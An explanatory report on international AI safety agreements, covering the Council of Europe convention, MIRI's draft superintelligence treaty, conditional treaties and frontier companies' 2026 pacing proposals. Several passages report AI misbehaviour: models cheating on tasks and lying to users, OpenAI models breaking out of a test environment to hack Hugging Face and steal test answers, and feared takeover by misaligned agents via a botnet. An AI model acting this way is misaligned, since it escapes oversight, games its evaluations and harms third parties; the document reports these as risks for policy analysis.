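# International agreements on AI safety: what they can achieve, what they cannot, and how to make them credible to countries and companies outside them

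## What an international AI safety agreement is, and who is outside it

An international AI safety agreement is an arrangement in which states, or the companies that build AI, promise one another to limit, slow or make safer the development of the most capable AI. The usual name for this technology is frontier AI, which covers both the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. As of early December 2026 no binding global treaty limits frontier AI. What governments and companies have made so far is narrower or weaker, and comes in four forms:

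- Binding treaties put legal duties on the states that ratify them. The Council of Europe (2024) opened one, its Framework Convention on AI, for signature on 5 September 2024.
- Political declarations set down what governments intend, without legal force. Governments at a British summit issued the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023.
- Bilateral arrangements join two governments or two of their agencies. One such arrangement led to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of a Chinese model, on 23 July.
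- Company pledges come from the developers themselves. A group of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024.

Some cooperation fits none of these very well. In July 2026, for instance, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a Seoul meeting of an international network of AI testing bodies. The members were working out best practice without promising any restraint.

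A party to an agreement is a state that has accepted it and is bound by it. A non-participant is any state or company outside the agreement, whether it refused to join or was never invited.

### Why anyone wants one

The dangers of AI can cross national borders. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would not necessarily stay in the country where it was trained. Misuse can also spread between countries, because many developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by having it attack a simulated corporate network. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of an attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and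 its safeguards did not prevent it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so UK AISI and CAISI extend the result only to small, weakly defended systems. Still, Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days of the test, and no government can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

Then there is the danger of conflict between states that each expect the winner of an AI race to dominate the loser.

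A country or company that slows down alone loses sales and perhaps military advantage, and gains little safety because its rivals carry on. President Trump has made a similar argument, resisting calls for stronger regulation on the ground that it could let China overtake the United States, and has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in a September 2026 essay for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, but conceded that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

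Such cooperation does not have to be a treaty. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal US–China agreement might be nearly impossible, and that it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. After the presidents met that month, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

### Who can build frontier AI

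Very few organisations can, if "frontier" keeps its strict meaning. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several other American firms, such as xAI and Meta, make models of their own. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, some with odd origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan delivers food; its LongCat 2.0 came out in June 2026 and by the end of the month ranked in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. (A high rank on a marketplace reflects price as well as ability, so this does not put Meituan at the frontier.)

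An agreement signed by three companies would cover most frontier AI development in the United States. In China, no small group of companies could make commitments on behalf of the rest, so a Chinese commitment would probably have to come from the state.

Chinese AI companies appear to trail American ones by roughly six to nine months, though estimates vary. On an index of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those data end in December 2025. In May 2026 CAISI ran nine benchmarks in fields from mathematics to software engineering and put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July CAISI (2026) judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which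 implies a lag of around half a year. The newest estimate is from 27 November, when *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a gap of up to nine months and pointed to export controls, still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Because that article is a warning about what may happen, it deserves less weight than the test results.

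The gap looks smaller on hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But even when the lag is short, there can be a large difference in the most serious attacks. In the Kimi K3 test, the most capable American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 out of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

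Chinese state media prefer to express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This may be consistent with the figures in months. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about 6 percent below the 154.0 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. The American model with the closest score to DeepSeek's was OpenAI's o4-mini, at 144.9, released in April 2025, so 6 percent on that scale corresponded to more than seven months. A percentage depends on where the scale starts, and months are the better unit for an agreement meant to gain time.

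A fair estimate of the United States' lead over China in general AI ability is six to nine months in late 2026. All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any that companies have not released. The lead also rests partly on computing power. The United States holds about 74 percent of the world's high-end capacity and China 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites.

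The size of the American lead over China affects what each side would want from a deal. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a lead of around seven months and an agreement that caps the computation used in training. According to Finke, a leader that cares about the risks and has a wider lead can insist that limits stay until the danger has passed, even if that is hard to verify, but one with a narrow lead needs conditions that everyone can check. China would worry that a limit on everyone might keep it in second place.

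### Three kinds of outsider

A holdout is a non-participant that is able, or will soon be able, to build frontier AI and could therefore undo the agreement. If either the United States or China refused a limit that the other accepted, the agreement could fail. Smaller holdouts matter too. Finke imagines an agreement among the NATO states and China, and a weaker state outside it that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building the data centre. The parties might then want to leave. International law lets a state leave a treaty after certain fundamental, unforeseen changes, and Finke thinks the emergence of an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties is likely to qualify. The agreement therefore has to make joining attractive to holdouts, or staying out unrewarding.

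A pledge covers only the companies that sign it, and the list of signatories soon becomes outdated as new competitors emerge. Xiaomi and Meituan were not contenders when companies signed the Seoul commitments. Xiaomi released its MiMo models only in 2025, and by Gul's account they made up nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter within a year. Meituan began competing in 2026. National law can bind latecomers like these without their consent, as long as their home government is willing. If it is unwilling, the government has to be persuaded rather than the company.

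Most countries are in neither position. These excluded countries have no frontier AI and bear the effects of an agreement they did not shape. They cannot undermine a limit by training a rival model, so pressure designed for holdouts would achieve nothing, and they would probably resent it. An agreement could still hurt them if it stopped developers from publishing model weights, even for good safety reasons. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on average, so a country with no AI developers can download something close to the frontier. Excluded countries need reassurance, meaning steps by the strong that give the weak reason to believe the strong will not harm them, coerce them or cut them off.

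### A binding treaty that mostly misses frontier AI

The Framework Convention on AI is the obvious candidate for a treaty that already does some of this work. It is not yet in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and in late October the EU was still the only one to have done so in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. China is not among them. Entry into force takes five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs at least four more. (Web pages that date its entry into force to 2025 are wrong.)

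The convention aims to keep the use and development of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If enough states ratify it, parties will have to take measures on privacy, discrimination and transparency, among other things, and require risk assessment and, where appropriate, testing before first use. They will also have to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each party will decide that for itself. The convention sets no limit on computation or on how capable the systems that developers build may be.

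The convention's duties apply fully only to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private firms, including frontier AI companies, each party need only "address risks and impacts" and may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private firms, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) argues that the lack of clarity about private firms threatens the convention's whole aim, because the private sector builds so much AI.

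Three exclusions remove most of the convention's remaining scope. The convention does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, which includes frontier training runs, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, in line with the Council of Europe's founding statute, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join. Finally, no party has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests.

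Opinio Juris slightly overstates the case in calling this last clause a "blanket exemption", because the text still requires security activities to respect international law and democratic institutions. That condition may not restrain governments much in practice, since each one decides what counts as security and no international body reviews the decision. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as saying that the convention's principles were so broad and full of caveats that their enforceability was in serious question.

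Despite its research exclusion, the convention still requires parties to share useful information about AI's effects on human rights and democracy, including risks that arise in research. The preamble also allows for later, more specific instruments. Countries took this approach to protecting the ozone layer, agreeing on a general convention in 1985 and then setting specific limits in the Montreal Protocol. Parties could conceivably add a protocol on frontier AI in the same way, though the convention doesn't require them to negotiate one.

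### What makes a promise credible

Even a treaty aimed at frontier AI would achieve little if nobody believed the parties would keep it. A commitment is credible when others can rely on it, which requires four things: others can observe whether the promiser is complying, the promiser would lose more by breaking the promise than by keeping it, the promise outlasts a change of government, and the promiser has addressed it to the party that doubts it. The Framework Convention is a useful example because it is weak on all four.

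Each party monitors its own compliance through a domestic oversight body, and reports on its measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. A party that suspected another of a breach would have little evidence beyond the other's own account. That would not be enough to check a training run inside a private data centre, though it may be enough for privacy law, which governments publish.

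The convention has no penalty for a breach either, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Stricter agreements may have the same problem. Finke considers a limit on training among great powers that cannot physically stop one another's AI development, and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation. Reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the others, and Finke is unsure whether trade between states with and without advanced AI would remain worthwhile. If it did not, a violator would lose less from a damaged reputation at a time when it had more to gain from cheating.

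The United States signed the convention in September 2024, four months before Trump returned to office, and has not ratified it. Even if it had, any later president could withdraw on three to four months' notice. A good agreement can still allow withdrawal. Finke argues that states that feel trapped are more likely to cheat, and recommends a four-month notice period for a limit on frontier AI, roughly how long the fastest frontier data-centre build so far has taken. The remaining parties could then respond before an outsider caught up.

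Whom a promise is meant for gets less attention than other questions about it. In his essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China, but also for the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. An American reader could see this as prudent. ABC News reported that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei gave Americans reasons to feel safe while slowing down, but gave Chinese officials very little to rely on. Excluded countries have different doubts, and the Framework Convention does little to address them. A state that did not help draft the convention can join only by invitation, after it enters into force and with the unanimous consent of the parties, and no African state has signed.

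## The case for a binding treaty to halt superintelligence

The Framework Convention does not restrict frontier training. Some AI researchers want a treaty that would do nearly the opposite, letting people keep the AI they already have but barring anyone from building anything much stronger. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

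The argument for a halt starts with how developers make AI. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, until the model does well at its training tasks. Engineers do not write the rules the model follows, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals it has acquired. Developers have only partly succeeded in stopping their models from cheating on tasks and lying to users. So far people have survived these failures and could try again, but they might not get another chance with a superintelligence that has the wrong goals. It could kill people to keep them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

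*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies are not on track to solve this problem, which researchers call alignment, before one of them builds a superintelligence. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit.

If they are right, the winner of this race, unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, would end up with a system it cannot control and be as exposed to it as the loser. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, "No country has an interest in ..." A halt would therefore serve the United States and China equally well, however little they trust each other.

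A halt would have to cover everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Companies can also reason that others will continue if they hold back. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

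### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues drafted a full agreement of fifteen articles, led by the United States and China. These two countries are the only initial members of its Executive Council. Both must consent to any new policy, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Other states join as parties, and the Council may later admit some of them. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, so two governments could rewrite every other party's duties. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as a reflection of who matters in AI and a way to keep decisions fast. That defence would do little to reassure an excluded country. Measures towards states that stay out range from withholding chips to, as a last resort, what MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations".

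The core of the draft is a compute cap, an upper limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). There are three bands:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
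- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model without a special exemption.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Without it, a developer could keep improving a powerful old model, perhaps one whose weights are public.

MIRI deliberately set its cap low, at 10²⁴ FLOP, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because it expects better algorithms to get more from the same computation by the time a treaty takes effect. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews such proposals and reports thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The website Keep the Future Human gives an example with a cap of 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's.

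People could evade a cap on training by training in secret, so the draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspection. The threshold of 16 comes from the training limits. At half their top speed, which is a realistic rate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

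The paper also considers a ban on research unavoidable, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much computation, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the old methods. Regulators could lower the limits to compensate, but after five years the 16-chip limit would have to fall to less than a tenth of one chip, which would mean inspecting gaming computers. A single invention can also deliver roughly two years of that progress at once. By one estimate cited in the paper, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

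The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. A division of the technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit.

The treaty would leave many activities legal. People could go on using existing models, and companies could keep their data centres, subject to monitoring. Chip factories could keep working, though the Council could limit their output. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would be unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities. The technical body could also let projects such as medical AI or self-driving cars exceed the training cap.

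### Getting there, and what it would cost

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path in six stages, which they do not present as a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and their governments would start tracking chips. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between officials, tell each other about their most consequential systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States announced in September 2026 would fit here, though neither limits anything. They would then negotiate the cap and test inspections, reaching the full agreement only in stage four. Countries would use the delay to work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.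 Superintelligence would be built safely in the last stage, so the plan would delay it, possibly by decades, rather than ban it permanently.

The gradual start makes the plan more politically plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the authors' case against waiting. They argue that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as limit training. In August 2025 the authors thought that existing models were not obviously capable of doing this much AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* has since found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, although it expresses less certainty about how much that would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. A treaty that followed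 years of confidence-building would probably need controls on use that the draft does not contain.

The paper is fairly open about the treaty's drawbacks. The world would forgo benefits from more capable AI, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections might leak secrets. Governments would gain powers that could help an authoritarian. The United States would give up its technological lead, which may be the hardest drawback to get President Trump to accept. The agreement might also fail, for instance if a party ran a covert project. The paper also concedes that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign.

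### Policing research

Limits on research reach much further into ordinary life than limits on training, which bear mostly on companies with large data centres. Under the draft, parties may not allow prohibited research or assist it by funding, teaching or publishing it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, governments would keep track of where former AI researchers work, and auditors would work inside some organisations. The authors think penalties may need to be severe, and they suggest in a footnote that parties might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

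It is reasonable to object that this is too intrusive for a free society. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and their best answer is the arithmetic above. If algorithms keep improving, a government that wants to prevent superintelligence will have to monitor either researchers or, eventually, home computers, and monitoring home computers would be worse.

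They also reply that the profession is small, since the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. This is less convincing, because about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies, whose research the draft also restricts, have around a million employees. The paper admits that a handful of people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary hardware would be hard to find. A worried government would most want to find those people, and it could be tempted to watch many others while looking for them.

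One legal precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have not settled whether the US constitution permits this. The government took a magazine to court over it in 1979 and then dropped the case.

Finally, the paper argues that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny than a treaty would, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. This is a serious worry, but the paper compares the treaty only with an unregulated race. A slower race under public oversight might reduce the danger with less policing.

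### Other designs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Most of its wording, including the training limits, matches the MIRI draft. The main difference is who decides. A new International Superintelligence Agency would have a 15-seat council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by the other parties. The council would decide most matters by majority, so neither superpower could block a surprise inspection alone. Under the MIRI draft, either could block one on its own soil, though each would also gather its own intelligence. Amendments would need every party's acceptance. The council arrangement is fairer to small states, but probably harder for large ones to accept, because they could be outvoted on a matter of national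 security.

The If Anyone Builds It draft is also harsher on researchers. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and allows the agency to monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment. The MIRI draft leaves both out.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and three co-authors, aims in its first phase to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the arrangement from collapsing under rivalry between states, and scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. Governments can plan around 20 years more easily than around an open-ended halt, but nobody can yet know whether alignment will take five years or fifty. The plan also relies on national regulators who are independent of politicians, which China's one-party system does not have.

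A conditional treaty would let AI development continue until the risk was judged too high. In November 2024, Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* proposed that signatories, including at least the United States and China, halt unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping control. Scholefield and colleagues described how such a treaty could work. Models above a compute threshold, civilian or military, would undergo audits during development, and a network of government AI safety institutes would judge the results. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the model's development. Several other proposals would let a joint international laboratory work above the limit, but this one would not.

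| Proposal | What starts the halt | How long it lasts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The agreement's entry into force | No end date; until the danger has passed | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| If Anyone Builds It | The treaty's entry into force | No end date | A new agency with a 15-seat council |
| *A Narrow Path* | Adoption of the first phase | 20 years | National regulators and international institutions |
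| Scholefield and colleagues | A finding of unacceptable risk | While the risk stays unacceptable | A network of AI safety institutes |

Whether the conditional treaty is more moderate than a halt depends on whether developers must prove safety or institutes must prove danger. An article in TIME suggests that developers of general AI should have to show that the risk of losing control is below, say, 0.002 percent a year, the level it gives as acceptable for nuclear reactors. Nobody can show that with current methods. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations are an immature science, and quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Applied strictly, the standard would stop all models above the treaty's threshold, which would amount to a halt. If the institutes had to prove danger instead, they might manage it only after someone had trained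 the dangerous model. The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues contains both ideas, since institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, but the duty to pause applies only when they determine that it is not. If test results were inconclusive, probably the most common case, the institutes would not be convinced, but the duty to pause would not apply.

### How large the danger has to be

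The claim that no country gains by building superintelligence first depends on the premise that the builder would probably lose control of it. Suppose that a country would gain *B* from a superintelligence it controlled and lose *C* from one that escaped, both compared with a world in which nobody builds one. If the chance of escape is *p*, building is worth it when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pC*. At a 90 percent chance of escape, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss, which is hard to imagine when the loss includes the country's own destruction. At 10 percent, the gain need only exceed a ninth of the loss. Many people would still refuse that gamble, but some governments might accept it, since governments have accepted some risk of nuclear war for decades in return for security.

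The evidence that Scher and colleagues cite mostly supports the lower figure. They say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the probability of catastrophe at 20 percent, and Amodei has said 10 to 25 percent. In a survey of researchers who publish at the top AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These numbers are alarming, but they do not show that superintelligence would *probably* be uncontrollable. Scher and colleagues say they will not fully defend their view of alignment in the paper, and they often fall back on the weaker claim that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

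That weaker claim is still a strong argument for doing something, since a 10 percent risk spread over a decade is about 1 percent a year, some 500 times the reactor standard. But it does not show that every government has a selfish reason to stop. Scher and colleagues themselves say that an aligned superintelligence could give its owner unrivalled economic and military power, and a government that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of getting that may well want to race. They point out that a halt would also help with unemployment, misuse and instability between states, so people who do not fear a loss of control might support one. That is true of the public, but the argument may be less persuasive to a government, because those dangers come with a working superintelligence, which is what the government wants.

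Even a very high risk would not make a treaty self-enforcing. It would remove a country's temptation to cheat while others complied, but that country could still suspect a less frightened rival of cheating. This is why so much of the MIRI draft concerns inspection.

For a reader who thinks the danger is real but smaller, the case for halting for decades is weak, but there is still a case for buying some time. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. Under a plan that Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would keep advancing but take perhaps a decade to do what might otherwise take a year. Noahpinion proposes a more gradual approach. Governments would prepare now, define the point at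 which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and push companies to slow down only if the companies pass it. Such plans give up fewer of AI's benefits than a long halt would. But they also leave each country with something to gain by going faster than the others, so its willingness to slow down will depend on whether it can see that its rivals are slowing down too.

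## The case for slowing down only if rivals do

AI companies are in much the same position as countries. Leaders of several frontier companies now say that AI development should slow down, but that a company slowing down alone mostly lets a less careful rival take its place. They instead offer a commitment to hold back that takes effect only if named others verifiably hold back too.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each gain 3 a month if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races against a slower rival gains 4 and leaves the rival with nothing. Racing brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead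 of nothing if the rival races, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer 3. If each company slows down only if the other does, and each can see what the other is doing, the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 2 each.

### Anthropic's offer and the employees' petition

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. *When AI builds itself*, a report from the Anthropic Institute, gives evidence that the company's AI model, Claude, already does much of the work of building the next Claude. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent in early 2025. One recurring test measures how much Claude can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled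 person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Claude was still much weaker than people at choosing which problems to work on. If that gap closed, AI systems could design and build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and people might lose the ability to follow or control the process.

The institute wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause, and that it expected Anthropic to use the option if reliable verification existed, though an expectation is weaker than a promise. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes the conditions, which are demanding. Several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The institute conceded that this is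 harder than nuclear arms control, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Goldstein also points out that the institute's report never mentions China, without which no global pause could work.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A week later employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", both technical and governance tools. The statement had 1,171 signatories at an early count and later listed 1,386. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's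 AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Because the signatories are employees, the statement does not commit any company, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording.

The signatories want to be able to slow down later if they have to, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, "They don't want a pause."

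They also disagree about how useful that ability would be. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone now knows people at rival companies see the need for coordination, and knows that the others know it. This makes it a little safer for a company to offer to slow down, since it has less reason to think its rivals would refuse, but it does not reduce what any of them could gain by cheating.

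### Amodei's plan, and whom it binds

In September, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote it because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

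He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend the time on alignment. Companies would go on training models, but would take the time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

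1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as the AI evaluator METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
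3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had come out against slowing down two days earlier.

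Amodei (2026) followed on 30 November with five principles for American legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes much of the detail. The first principle would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and the third would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

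The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. The fifth principle is pacing. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research, because he doubts anyone can yet reliably judge whether a model is safe enough.

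Very little of this binds anyone so far. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and has begun working with the evaluators. The White House has advocated similar steps for the rest of the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. The second step has produced public agreement but no terms, and the third has produced an incident channel between the United States and China, which restrains neither country. None of the five principles is law. Only Anthropic has taken on a duty, which rests on its own promise, and embedded evaluators let others see whether a company has slowed down without making it do so.

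A law would solve much of the problem between American companies, because it would bind all of them on the same day and none would have to trust another's promise, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The United States could not take that much time and stay ahead unless something also slowed China down, which is partly why he would keep the restrictions on chip exports. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, which makes an international deal nearly unavoidable. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then resume slowly if negotiations fail.

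### Why companies cannot just agree among themselves

Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The main obstacle is competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Three companies that agreed to improve their products more slowly would look a lot like a cartel to a court or a customer.

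Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself could be harmful, and said that argument should be made to Congress. AI companies would have a stronger safety case than the engineers did, but it would rest on a kind of argument the court has already rejected.

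The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing safety test results is much easier to defend than a joint limit on how capable anyone's model may be, but pacing requires such a limit. Companies are also allowed to lobby the government together, so a joint petition to Washington is legally much safer than a private deal. Congress could exempt pacing agreements from competition law, or set the pace itself, which would make an agreement between companies unnecessary. Until it does either, a company that would rather not slow down has a defensible legal reason not to negotiate.

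### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 30 November

A company can still slow down by itself. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main purpose was to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

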